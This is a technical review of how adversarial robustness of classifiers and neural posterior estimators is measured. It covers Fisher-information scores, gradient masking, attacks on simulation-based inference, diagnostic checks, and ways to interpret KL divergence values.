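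Saturation is the likely explanation, but it is unproven because the paper does not report how confident VGG16 was. A similar case supports it. ResNet18 had an R_spec of 24,510.91 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and Zhang and colleagues point to very certain outputs and many outliers to explain that score.

VGG16's first place is probably correct, since CW, which bypasses the softmax, also succeeded least often on it. Its R_spec is 784 times that of ResNet18, but this does not mean it is 784 times as robust. Another table in the paper lists an R_spec of 1.04 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four architectures. The paper does not specify whether those models were trained on attacks.

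### Gradient masking

Saturation also interferes with attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though they exist. A score computed from gradients can fail for the same reason.

Rounding makes saturation worse. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding e^(−g) to 1 has no effect once the gap g exceeds about 16.6. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that standard software then returns a gradient of zero for the top class's score, while the gradients for the other scores stay nonzero.

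This error barely affects λmax, because nearly all of λmax comes from the less probable classes. The computed value stays accurate until e^(−g) rounds to zero, at a gap g of about 104. More precise arithmetic would therefore not remove the problem in the one-input example, where the small value of I(x) is correct.

Gaps large enough to make the gradient exactly zero occur in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A ResNet-20 trained on clear examples gave its predicted class an average probability of 1.0 to four decimal places. PGD's gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested, so the attack had no direction to follow. If λmax also rounds to zero on even one image, R_spec is infinite.

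A common remedy for vanishing gradients is to rescale the class scores before computing gradients. Rescaling leaves the predicted label unchanged, so any perturbation that changes the rescaled model's label also changes the original's. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished for almost every input value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

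The best factor depends on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the scores by 10 to attack a model that had seemed robust to ordinary PGD. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method that instead rescales each input's scores so that the gap equals 1.

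In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the confidence of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They divided its class scores by a small constant, which raised its average confidence from 97% to 99.98%. Its accuracy stayed at 89% on clean reviews but rose from 18% to 54% under an attack that replaces words. When they instead chose the constant on separate data to make the confidence realistic, accuracy under a new attack fell back to 18%.

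The extra robustness was illusory because the attack scores each replacement word by how much it changes the probabilities, which barely move when a model is extremely confident. Training can also cause this by accident. Raina and colleagues found that the gradient normalization step in one adversarial training method made models just as overconfident.

The classifiers with slopes 1 and 10 likewise differ only in the scale of their scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the reciprocal score from 5.1 to 220 without any training or change to the labels.

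For the KL divergence, however, the probabilities are themselves the output, so a model sharpened by rescaling behaves differently, and a score for a recalibrated copy would describe another model. Raina and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the perturbation on the recalibrated copy and then evaluating it on the original. The same procedure should work for the worst-case KL.

Gradients can also vanish for reasons unrelated to confidence. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, adds a first layer that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The layer hardly changes the model's output, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER scores a fragile model as if its output were constant. I(x) would also be zero. Goodfellow stresses that the user sees a good score and gets no warning.

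Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER uses the class scores, so softmax saturation cannot affect it, and that it samples many points around each image. For rounding layers, they substitute the gradient of the identity function. With this correction, reducing the colour depth of ImageNet pictures no longer inflated CLEVER, which fell from 0.142 to 0.102 when the target was the second most probable class. The same substitution would work for λmax. But the Fisher score lacks the other two protections because it uses the softmax probabilities and only the clean input.

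### The score as a diagnostic

In response to such concerns, Zhang and colleagues say they do not intend their score to replace attacks. In their view, an attack measures how robust a model is against that attack, while the Fisher score helps explain why the model is vulnerable. But they also suggest that R_spec can replace CW to some extent, which is inconsistent with this position.

Computing the score R_norm for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took about three times as long as running PGD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limited GPU memory.

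A later paper from the same group allows a further comparison with attacks. For ResNet-18 models trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report the median λmax, which a few extreme images cannot distort, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks.

| Training method | Median λmax | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.93 |
| MIFGSM | 0.226 | 64.11 |
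| PGD | 0.144 | 62.37 |
| PIFGSM | 0.133 | 64.22 |
| SPP (new) | 0.113 | 70.15 |
| SCP (new) | 0.029 | 70.47 |

The two new methods have the lowest medians and the highest accuracy, as the theory predicts. Among the four older methods, however, TRADES has both the highest median and the highest accuracy. One of the new methods has a median four times lower than the other's, but its accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points higher.

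Confidence may again be the reason. TRADES penalizes the KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, which discourages extreme probabilities. Less extreme probabilities raise λmax. Wei and colleagues do not report average confidence for each method, so their results cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

λmax combines the gap between the top class scores with how steeply that gap changes with the input. Explaining why a model is vulnerable would require separating the two. In the one-input example, both are 1 for the first classifier and 10 for the second, so reporting them separately would show that the second classifier is more confident but no further from its decision boundary.

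## Telling a broken estimate from a posterior that ought to move

A posterior is inferred from data, so it should change when the data change. A large worst-case KL can mean either that an attack broke the estimate or that the model responded correctly to different evidence. The KL can also be small because the model is robust or because it hardly uses its input.

The extreme case is a model that returns the prior for every input. No perturbation changes its output, so its score is exactly zero at every tolerance, and no useful model can score better. The KL definition of robustness to outliers that Bharti and colleagues use has the same loophole, because a model that ignores its data satisfies it with a bound of zero.

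A more direct measure compares the estimate for the perturbed input with the exact posterior for that same input:

D(p(θ|x + δ) || q(θ|x + δ))

This error is zero for exact inference, however far the posterior moves, and positive for a model that wrongly ignores the data. In the earlier example, θ has the prior N(0, 1) and we measure it once with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table compares four models for this example at the clean input x = 0, with a tolerance of 0.1.

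| Model | Posterior estimate for input x | Worst-case KL (nats) | Error at x = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | N(0.99x, 1/101) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Prior only | N(0, 1) | 0 | 1.82 |
| Wrong sign | N(−0.99x, 1/101) | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| Twice too sensitive | N(1.98x, 1/101) | 1.98 | 0.50 |

The worst-case KL ranks the useless model first. It also gives the same value to exact inference and to a model whose estimate moves by the right amount in the wrong direction. Checking accuracy at the clean input would not distinguish the last two, because both are exact at x = 0.

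Computing the error requires the exact posterior at the perturbed input, and people mostly use NPE when they can't easily compute that posterior. Researchers therefore rely on theory about how far exact posteriors move and on indirect checks of the estimate.

### How far exact posteriors move

Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, proved that under mild conditions the exact posterior depends continuously on the data, so a small enough perturbation changes the posterior as little as we like. For the Hellinger and total variation distances, it is enough that the likelihood is positive, varies continuously with the data, and stays below some function of θ that has a finite average under the prior. These conditions hold for practically any simulator when the data are a finite number of readings with Gaussian noise, so we don't have to analyse the simulator's code.

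The KL divergence also requires that, for all data sets near x, the absolute value of the log-likelihood stay below a function of θ with a finite average under the posterior. Latz calls this condition much more restrictive, but it holds automatically with finitely many readings and Gaussian noise. Parameters whose simulated data lie far from x have a very negative log-likelihood, but the posterior gives them exponentially little weight.

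Continuity does not determine how small the perturbation has to be. In one of Latz's examples, an instrument records the cube of a noisy measurement, x = (θ + noise)³, where θ and the noise both have the distribution N(0, 1). The exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean ∛x/2 and variance 1/2. Moving x from 0 to 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 0.0025 nats. A perturbation 1,000 times smaller gives 1/100 of that, whereas a quadratic formula would predict a millionth. The input Fisher information is infinite at x = 0 even though nothing is wrong with the inference, and taking the cube root of the data first makes it finite.

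Sprungk provides a rate. Let the misfit Φ(θ) be the negative log-likelihood, shifted so that its smallest value is zero, and let the evidence Z be the average of exp(−Φ) under the prior. With Φ′ and Z′ for the perturbed data x′,

D(p(θ|x) || p(θ|x′)) ≤ 2 E|Φ − Φ′| / min(Z, Z′)

where E is the average under the prior. The evidence is close to zero when only a small part of the prior fits the data well, which is also when the posterior is much narrower than the prior. The bound therefore grows as the posterior concentrates. It is too loose to serve as a practical limit. When x moves from 0 to 0.1 in the example with noise 0.1, the bound is about 160 nats and the true divergence is 0.495.

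An upper bound can only show that sensitivity may grow. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds and conclude that in general sensitivity must grow as the posterior concentrates. Their lower bounds also divide by the evidence Z, but they contain the factor exp(−M), where M is the largest misfit of any parameter the prior allows. Since exp(−M) is the smallest likelihood and Z is the average likelihood, exp(−M)/Z is never more than 1.

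More accurate data can shrink this ratio to almost zero. For a uniform prior between −1 and 1 and an observation of 0, the ratio is 0.71 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but about 10⁻²¹ when the standard deviation is 0.1, so the lower bound guarantees almost nothing. Cvetković and Lie's argument works if the evidence falls while M stays the same, which does not happen when a more accurate instrument reduces the noise. The bounds also require M to be finite, and they acknowledge that this excludes a linear simulator with Gaussian noise and unbounded parameters.

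A direct calculation for that linear case is more convincing. With noise of 0.1, changing x by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.5 nats. With noise of 0.01, the same change gives 50 nats, even though the inference is exact in both cases. The posterior mean moves by about 0.1 each time, but the posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the shift grows from one standard deviation to ten. Even a small shift therefore moves a narrow posterior onto values of θ that had almost no probability before.

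It therefore makes sense to compare the tolerance with the noise. When the noise is 0.01, a perturbation of 0.01 again gives 0.5 nats. More generally, suppose the simulator is linear, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every reading, and the prior is Gaussian. The largest eigenvalue of the exact input Fisher information is then below 1/σ², so the exact posterior can move by at most ½(ε/σ)² nats, regardless of the number of readings or parameters.

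Nonlinear simulators can exceed this limit. If x is a noise-free output g(θ) plus Gaussian noise, the gradient of the log posterior with respect to x is (g(θ) − E[g])/σ², where E[g] is the posterior mean of g. The exact I(x) is therefore the posterior variance of g divided by σ⁴. Suppose two equally plausible explanations of the data have noise-free outputs 3σ below and 3σ above x. The posterior variance of g is then 9σ², and I(x) is 9/σ². I(x) is this large because a small shift in x makes one explanation much more plausible than the other.

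The same formula suggests a check for such simulators that takes little compute. We can draw parameters from the network's clean estimate, run the simulator on them without noise, and divide the variance of the outputs by σ⁴. If the network's input Fisher information is far larger than the result, its response to small perturbations is inconsistent with its clean estimate.

### Attacks on six simulators and a crab's neural circuit

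Gloeckler and colleagues carried out the main study of NPE under attack, using six simulators. One of them, the image-generating half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), is a neural network that turns three numbers into a picture of a handwritten digit.

| Simulator | Unknown parameters | Values in each input | Source of the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 10 | 10 | Formula |
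| Predator–prey (Lotka–Volterra) | 4 | 100 population densities | MCMC |
| Handwritten digits (VAE) | 3 | 784 pixels | MCMC |
| Firing neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 7 | 200 voltages | Not computed |
| Epidemic (SIR) | 2 | 50 infection levels | MCMC |
| Epidemic on a grid (spatial SIR) | 2 | 900 grid cells | Not computed |

Instead of the field's established benchmarks, they used simulators with more data values, which might make attacks easier. The results may therefore overstate the risk for problems with only a few summary statistics.

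The main experiments used a masked autoregressive flow, a kind of normalizing flow, trained on 100,000 simulations. The attack changed the estimate more than random noise did at every tolerance, by several orders of magnitude on every simulator except the linear one, where the gap was smaller. Gloeckler and colleagues repeated the attacks on four other estimators (two kinds of Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians and a neural spline flow) and with only 1,000 or 10,000 training simulations. The five types were about equally robust, with minor exceptions when training data were scarce, so flexible networks are not the source of the problem.

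The last experiment used a model of the pyloric network, a small circuit in the nervous system of the crab *Cancer borealis*. The model has 31 parameters: eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons, plus seven synapses. The input is three voltage traces with 800 readings each. Gloeckler and colleagues ran 8 million simulations and trained the network on the 750,000 that were physiologically plausible. The trained network was still vulnerable. Parameters drawn from its estimate reproduced the data closely when the traces were clean, but not after the attack, when the estimates were also overconfident on average.

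Earlier studies of this circuit trained on hand-crafted summaries of the traces. Gloeckler and colleagues note that experts can design such summaries to withstand particular perturbations, so the result for raw traces may not hold for summaries.

On the linear simulator, an accurate network's divergence can be no larger than the exact worst case, ½λmaxε², at any tolerance. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so by the limit above this worst case is at most 0.6 nats at the smallest tolerance and 227 nats at the largest. A network with a divergence of over 200 nats at the largest tolerance could therefore be changing its posterior exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

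Networks trained on 1,000 simulations could far exceed the ceiling. The axis for their divergences is labeled up to 100 million nats, compared with 100 nats for networks trained on 10,000 or 100,000 simulations.

With more training data, most networks came close to the ceiling, but the mixtures and spline flows stayed below it. If the attack on them was strong enough, this gap is also an error, because their estimates change too little with the evidence. An accurate network must match the ceiling, but matching it does not prove accuracy, because the wrong-sign model in the first table would match it perfectly.

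More training data does not necessarily lower the score on other simulators. For the epidemic on a grid, the axis labels rise from 0.01 nats with 1,000 simulations to 1 nat with 100,000. This is only a rough indication, but it would make sense if a poorly trained network stays close to the prior and hardly reacts to its input.

### How the study showed that the estimates were wrong

A large divergence on the other simulators could in principle be legitimate, so Gloeckler and colleagues looked for independent evidence that the attacked estimates were wrong.

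One check is predictive simulation, which means drawing parameters from the estimate for the perturbed input, running the simulator with them, and comparing the simulated data with that input. The two should look alike if the estimate is close to the exact posterior and the simulator can produce data like the perturbed input. In the published examples, the simulated data matched neither the clean nor the perturbed input. For the neuron, the original recording contained one voltage spike and the perturbation was barely visible, but parameters from the attacked estimate produced two spikes. Nothing in the perturbed recording suggested a second spike, so the network was clearly wrong.

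The check is less conclusive when the simulator can't produce the perturbed input. In the epidemic example, the simulator's noise is proportional to the number of infections, so it can't account for the late second rise in infections. No parameters fit these data well, and even the exact posterior would fail the check.

A broken estimate can also pass the check. Suppose the thrown ball lands at 13 metres and an attack deletes the estimate's peak at 65 degrees, leaving only the one at 25 degrees. Throws at 25 degrees land at 13 metres too, so the predictive simulations still match the observation even though the estimate has lost half of the plausible angles.

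Expected coverage can detect that loss because it measures how often the estimate's high-density regions contain the true parameters. In Gloeckler and colleagues' experiments, stronger attacks made the estimates overconfident about the wrong parameters, and attacks reduced coverage much more than random noise did.

An attack that lowers coverage harms anyone who wants to know the true parameters, but the network may still be following Bayes' rule. The perturbed input is not a fair draw from the simulator, so the exact posterior loses coverage too. In the Gaussian example with noise 0.1, a perturbation of 0.1 moves the exact posterior by one standard deviation, and its 95% interval then contains the true θ only 83% of the time. With noise 0.01 and the same perturbation, the interval almost never contains it.

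High coverage can also mislead. Deistler and colleagues warn that a model that always returns the prior passes the coverage test perfectly. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) therefore recommends combining coverage with predictive simulations, which such a model would usually fail.

Errors can also cancel, because coverage is an average over many inputs. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), this makes coverage a necessary but not a sufficient condition for accuracy, even with a single parameter. Suppose a model's 95% regions are too wide for half of the inputs and always contain the true parameters, but are too narrow for the other half and contain them 90% of the time. The overall coverage is exactly 95%. Testing one input at a time would avoid this,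 but *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) points out that such a test needs samples from the exact posterior for that input, which are usually unavailable.

A stricter test, TARP, uses regions placed around random reference points instead of the estimate's own high-density regions. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) explains that, in the ideal limit, an estimate that passes for all reference points is guaranteed to equal the exact posterior almost everywhere. "Almost everywhere" refers to the data that the simulator produces, so the guarantee does not extend to inputs that the simulator would practically never generate, and an attacker can look for such inputs.

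The comparison with MCMC comes closest to measuring the error directly. Gloeckler and colleagues could evaluate the likelihood for three of the nonlinear simulators. For these, they ran 100 parallel MCMC chains, trained a normalizing flow on the results, and used the flow to propose the final samples. For 100 pairs of clean and perturbed inputs, they then measured the squared MMD between the network's estimate and the MCMC posterior for the same input. The two agreed fairly well on clean data, but the distance increased considerably under attack.

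Plots of individual posteriors show that a large KL can have different causes. For the handwritten digits, the exact posterior hardly moved under attack while the network's estimate moved a lot, so nearly all of the divergence was error. The predator–prey model behaved similarly. For the epidemic model, the exact posterior also changed substantially, so part of the divergence was a legitimate response to different data. The network's estimate still didn't match the new exact posterior, and moved seemingly at random.

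This is the best evidence in the study, but it covers few inputs and leaves out the firing neuron and the crab circuit. MCMC is also an approximation and can miss a peak, and the MMD depends on the choice of kernel.

Finally, Gloeckler and colleagues checked whether different networks had the same weak spots by plotting, for each type of estimator, the epidemic parameters that had generated the most vulnerable inputs. The vulnerable regions differed, with some overlap between similar estimators such as the two Gaussian ones. All of the networks approximate the same exact posterior, so if the attacks had exploited only that posterior's sensitivity, the same inputs should have been the most vulnerable for every network. Some of the vulnerable regions contained plenty of training data, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

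The comparison suggests that the networks' errors matter, but it does not measure how much. An imperfect search could also find different inputs for different networks. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

### Estimating the error with importance weights

If the likelihood has a formula, importance sampling can assess an estimate without running MCMC for each input. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, use it to check a network that infers the properties of merging black holes from gravitational-wave data. They draw n parameter values θᵢ from the estimate and give each one the weight

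wᵢ = p(x|θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ|x)

If the estimate is exact, all the weights are equal. The sample efficiency, (Σwᵢ)² / (n Σwᵢ²), is then 1, and it falls towards zero as the weights become more uneven.

The efficiency is closely related to the error defined at the start of this section. With enough samples, it approaches 1 / E[p(θ|x)/q(θ|x)], where the average is over the exact posterior. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so

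D(p(θ|x) || q(θ|x)) ≤ −ln(efficiency)

The weights also give an estimate of the divergence itself. With Wᵢ = wᵢ/Σwⱼ, it is

D(p(θ|x) || q(θ|x)) ≈ Σ Wᵢ ln wᵢ − ln(Σwᵢ / n)

Computing this at x + δ instead of x gives the error under attack, which does not penalize a model for legitimate movement.

When Dax and colleagues attacked their network, the efficiency fell from 1.48% to 0.006%, which raised the upper bound on the error from 4.2 to 9.7 nats. The error itself need not have risen by the same amount, but such a low efficiency is a reason not to trust the estimate. The team otherwise found the network hard to attack. For comparison, the median efficiency on 42 real events was 10.9% with one of their two signal models, and a recording with a glitch in one detector and no signal gave about 0.001%.

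The weights can also correct the estimate, because the weighted samples follow the exact posterior if there are enough of them. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) still uses this correction, for posteriors over 21 parameters. The correction removes the network's error but not the effect of tampering, since it gives the correct posterior for the altered data.

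A high efficiency can be misleading if the estimate has lost a peak. In the ball example, an estimate with only the peak at 25 degrees would give its samples nearly equal weights and an efficiency close to 100%, even though it misses half of the exact posterior. Dax and colleagues argue that NPE should avoid this because its training loss heavily penalizes missing mass. But that penalty applies to simulated data, and an attacker looks for inputs where training provided little guidance.

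### Work since 2023

No replication of the attacks on NPE appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) cites the study for its defence, which trades some accuracy for robustness. Most of the newer work deals with misspecification, where the simulator misdescribes the real data, and it helps explain why the attacks succeed.

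O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, also note that NPE training targets accuracy only on average over simulated data. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, use the term "amortisation gap" for the difference between this average and the accuracy at a particular observation. If the observation lies where the simulator rarely or never produces data, the network must extrapolate and often returns an overconfident or misleading posterior.

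Khoo and colleagues also attribute the fragility of NPE to observations that differ from the training data. An attacker can exploit the same weakness, but picks the most damaging change for each input, whereas a faulty simulator's errors are not chosen to do damage. A method that handles misspecified simulators well may therefore still have a high worst-case KL.

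## Reading the number: scale, dimension and decisions

Even when the checks confirm that an attack broke an estimate, a score of 0.5 nats means little to most people. To interpret it, we can compare the change in the estimate with a simpler one that has the same score, work out which probabilities the score limits, or ask whether the change would alter a decision.

### A fair coin and a biased one

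McCulloch proposed translating k nats into a pair of coins. One is fair and the other lands heads with probability q. The divergence from the fair coin to the biased one is −½ ln[4q(1 − q)]. Setting this equal to k and solving for q gives

q = ½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−2k)))

A divergence of 0.5 nats gives a q of 0.90. By this measure, the attack does as much damage as persuading a forecaster that an event has a 90% chance when its real chance is 50%. In McCulloch's example with the five exponential observations, the two priors differed as much as coins with heads probabilities of 0.50 and 0.65, and the resulting posteriors differed as much as coins with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.97.

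Statisticians still use the coin to decide whether a single observation has too much influence on a posterior. *Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models* (2024) flags an observation if removing it causes a divergence of at least 0.223 nats, equivalent to q = 0.8. *A Bayesian Proportional Mean Model Using Panel Binary Data* (2025) lists the same threshold. This threshold is only a convention, and it would be a poor pass mark for robustness to attacks, because even an exact posterior can move by more than 0.223 nats if the tolerance is large enough.

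The coin comparison is of little use for large divergences, because q is already 0.99999 at 5 nats and attacks on NPE can produce thousands of nats. McCulloch also gives a comparison that does not saturate, in which k nats is the divergence between two Gaussians of equal width whose means differ by √(2k) standard deviations. A divergence of 50 nats then corresponds to a shift of 10 standard deviations, and 5,000 nats to a shift of 100.

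The table adds two other changes to a Gaussian estimate that produce the same forward KL.

| Forward KL (nats) | Biased coin, q | Mean shifts by (standard deviations) | Or standard deviation shrinks to | Or standard deviation grows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 91% | 111% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 75% | 142% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 56% | 251% |
| 1 | 0.965 | 1.4 | 47% | 437% |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 3.2 | 27% | 24,500% |

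McCulloch defends the coin by arguing that KL has the same meaning on any space of outcomes, so any pair of distributions can represent every other pair with the same divergence. But the changes in one row of the table can have very different consequences. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) call the calibration of KL an open problem and doubt that the coin works well for continuous distributions. In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) reply that sets of distributions within a given KL are "rather abstract objects", so their size is hard to choose by intuition.

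Robert and Rousseau also point out that a fixed KL corresponds to very little movement when the posterior is narrow. A shift of 0.5 nats is one standard deviation, which might be 1 millimetre for one estimate and 0.001 millimetres for another. A model with a narrow estimate can therefore have a high score even though the attack moves its answer too little to matter. Reporting the shift in the parameter's own units as well as in nats would reveal this.

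*Bayesian influence diagnostics using normalizing functional Bregman divergence* (2019) also reports that it is difficult to tell from a KL value whether an observation is influential. It proposes a rescaled measure between 0 and 1 that averages about 1/n over n ordinary observations. A similar rescaling of attack scores, such as dividing each by their total, would show which inputs are most vulnerable but not how vulnerable the model is overall.

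### What the divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality, which came up earlier, converts a KL value into a limit on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof:

1. Pick any event and record only whether it happens. This turns the two distributions into two coins, with probabilities p and q. Discarding information in this way cannot increase the KL divergence.
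2. The divergence between the coins is the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(p − q)².
3. The original divergence is therefore at least 2(p − q)² for every event, including the one whose probability changes the most.

At 2 nats Pinsker's limit reaches 1. Above that it is empty, because no probability can change by more than 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always gives a limit below 1 if the divergence is finite:

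total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to 1.594 nats and looser above that. The last column of the next table gives the actual total variation when a Gaussian's mean shifts but its width stays the same.

| KL (nats) | Pinsker limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | Actual, Gaussian mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
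| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 5 | none | 0.997 | 0.89 |

Suppose an attack causes a divergence of 0.01 nats. An interval that held 95% of the clean estimate's probability then still holds at least 88% of the perturbed estimate's. The inequalities also limit the change in the expected value of any bounded loss. If a decision can cost between £0 and £1,000, its expected cost changes by at most £71. Choosing the best action under the perturbed estimate, rather than the best under the clean one, adds at most £141 to the expected cost calculated from the clean estimate. This limit is twice as large because the attack can make the good action look worse and the bad one look better.

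Total variation is symmetric, so both inequalities hold for forward and reverse KL, and we can use whichever KL is smaller. But the inequalities apply only to the perturbation that produced the measured KL, and the attack may have missed a worse one.

The limits also apply to absolute changes in probability, so they are weak for rare events. A forward KL of 0.01 nats allows an attack to raise the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 1.35%. An insurer would care about that change, even though it is far below the limit of 7 percentage points.

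A small KL divergence constrains the means and variances of unbounded parameters much less. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018), in *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations*, prove that if the divergence k is below 1, the squared difference between the means is at most k/(1 − k) times the sum of the two variances. This bound is useful only if neither variance is large. In the earlier example, where 1% of the mass moves to N(1000, 1), the forward KL is 0.01 nats. The bound allows the mean to shift by up to 10.03, and it actually shifts by 10.

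Huggins and colleagues show that, at a divergence of 5 nats, the mean can shift by 148 of the clean estimate's standard deviations, provided that the perturbed estimate is also about 148 times as wide as the clean one. They prove that the variance can grow without limit while the divergence stays below 0.802 nats, and their calculations suggest that 0.12 nats is enough. Anyone who uses the mean or standard deviation of an estimate should therefore check directly how much the attack changes them.

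### More parameters, more nats

When the parameters are independent under both estimates, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for the individual parameters. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one parameter adds 0.005 nats. If an attack shifts every parameter by that much, the total is 0.155 nats for the 31 parameters of the crab circuit and 50 nats for a model with 10,000 parameters.

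The 50 nats reflect a real change in the posterior, but the change in any single parameter is small. No probability for a single parameter changes by more than 0.04. The average of all 10,000 parameters, however, shifts by 0.1, which is ten times its standard deviation of 0.01. Whether the attack matters therefore depends on whether someone uses the parameters one at a time or adds them up.

*The Influence of Misspecified Covariance on False Discovery Control* (2017) suggests dividing the divergence by the number of dimensions. This makes the values for large and small models look more similar, but it hides how the divergence is distributed across parameters. With 31 parameters, an average of 0.5 nats could mean that every parameter shifts by one standard deviation, or that 30 do not change and one shifts by 5.6 standard deviations.

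Correlations complicate this further. Suppose two parameters have a correlation of 0.99 and an attack shifts each by 0.1 standard deviations. The divergence for each parameter alone is 0.005 nats. If both shift in the same direction, the joint divergence is also about 0.005 nats. If they shift in opposite directions, it is 1 nat, because the clean estimate is much narrower in that direction. Adding the separate divergences would give 0.01 nats in both cases.

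Watson and Holmes recommend measuring the divergence only on the quantities that enter the loss. If a neuroscientist needs just one conductance out of 31 parameters, the relevant number is the divergence for that conductance. It can't exceed the joint divergence, since ignoring the other 30 parameters discards information. An attack on that conductance should maximize this divergence instead of the joint one, because the perturbation that most changes the joint posterior may hardly change the estimate of that conductance.

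### When a small divergence changes a decision

A classifier's label can change at a tiny KL and survive a much larger one:

| Clean probabilities | Perturbed probabilities | Forward KL (nats) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0008 | Flips |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.10 | Stays |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.999999, 0.000001) | 1.06 | Stays |

With two classes, the label can flip only if the perturbed probabilities reach (0.5, 0.5). If p is the clean probability of the predicted class, this requires a KL divergence of at least p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) nats, which is 0.0002 for p = 0.51, 0.37 for p = 0.9 and 0.69 for p = 0.999. A worst-case KL below this threshold rules out a flip, but a value above it doesn't show that the label flipped, since the attack may have made the model more confident in the same label.

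Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the relation between KL and flips in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for example by storing its weights less precisely, and slightly changes its predictions. Felicio compared each copy with its original and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The study involved no attacks and left the inputs unchanged, so the exact ratios may not carry over to adversarial perturbations.

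For small changes, the share of flipped tokens was roughly proportional to the square root of the mean KL. This is because a small change in the token scores shifts the gap between the top two in proportion to its size, while the KL grows with the square of its size. The constant ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text, so a mean KL of 0.01 nats could correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipping.

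Total variation tracked the share of flipped tokens much more closely than KL did. The ratio of that share to the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the altered copies. Felicio also compared compression methods across different models and texts, in cases where their flip rates differed by at least 10%. The method with the higher flip rate had the lower KL in 11% of these comparisons, but the lower total variation in only 1%.

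KL works better within a single model and text, where Felicio found that nine unrelated kinds of alteration followed nearly the same curve. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) similarly reports that KL correlates well with flips in compressed models, though it defines flips more narrowly, as answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

With continuous parameters, the decision may be which treatment to fund or when to screen patients. Watson and Holmes reanalysed a model of breast cancer screening in which the best schedule started at age 59 and repeated every 15 months. A very small worst-case change to the posterior, measured by reverse KL, made another schedule the best. But the schedules had almost the same expected loss, so counting changed decisions would exaggerate the damage. Watson and Holmes call such a problem loss robust but not decision robust.

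In their synthetic example of whether to fund a vaccine, a very small worst-case change to the posterior also reversed the decision, while random changes usually did not. The status quo had the lower expected loss but a greater risk of very high losses, and the worst-case change gave those losses more weight.

### Why the mean can mislead

Felicio attributes most of the variation between texts to averaging. Suppose one model has a KL of 0.01 nats on every token, while another has a KL of 1 nat on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats. But if the probability of a flip is proportional to the square root of a token's KL, the first model has ten times as many flips as the second.

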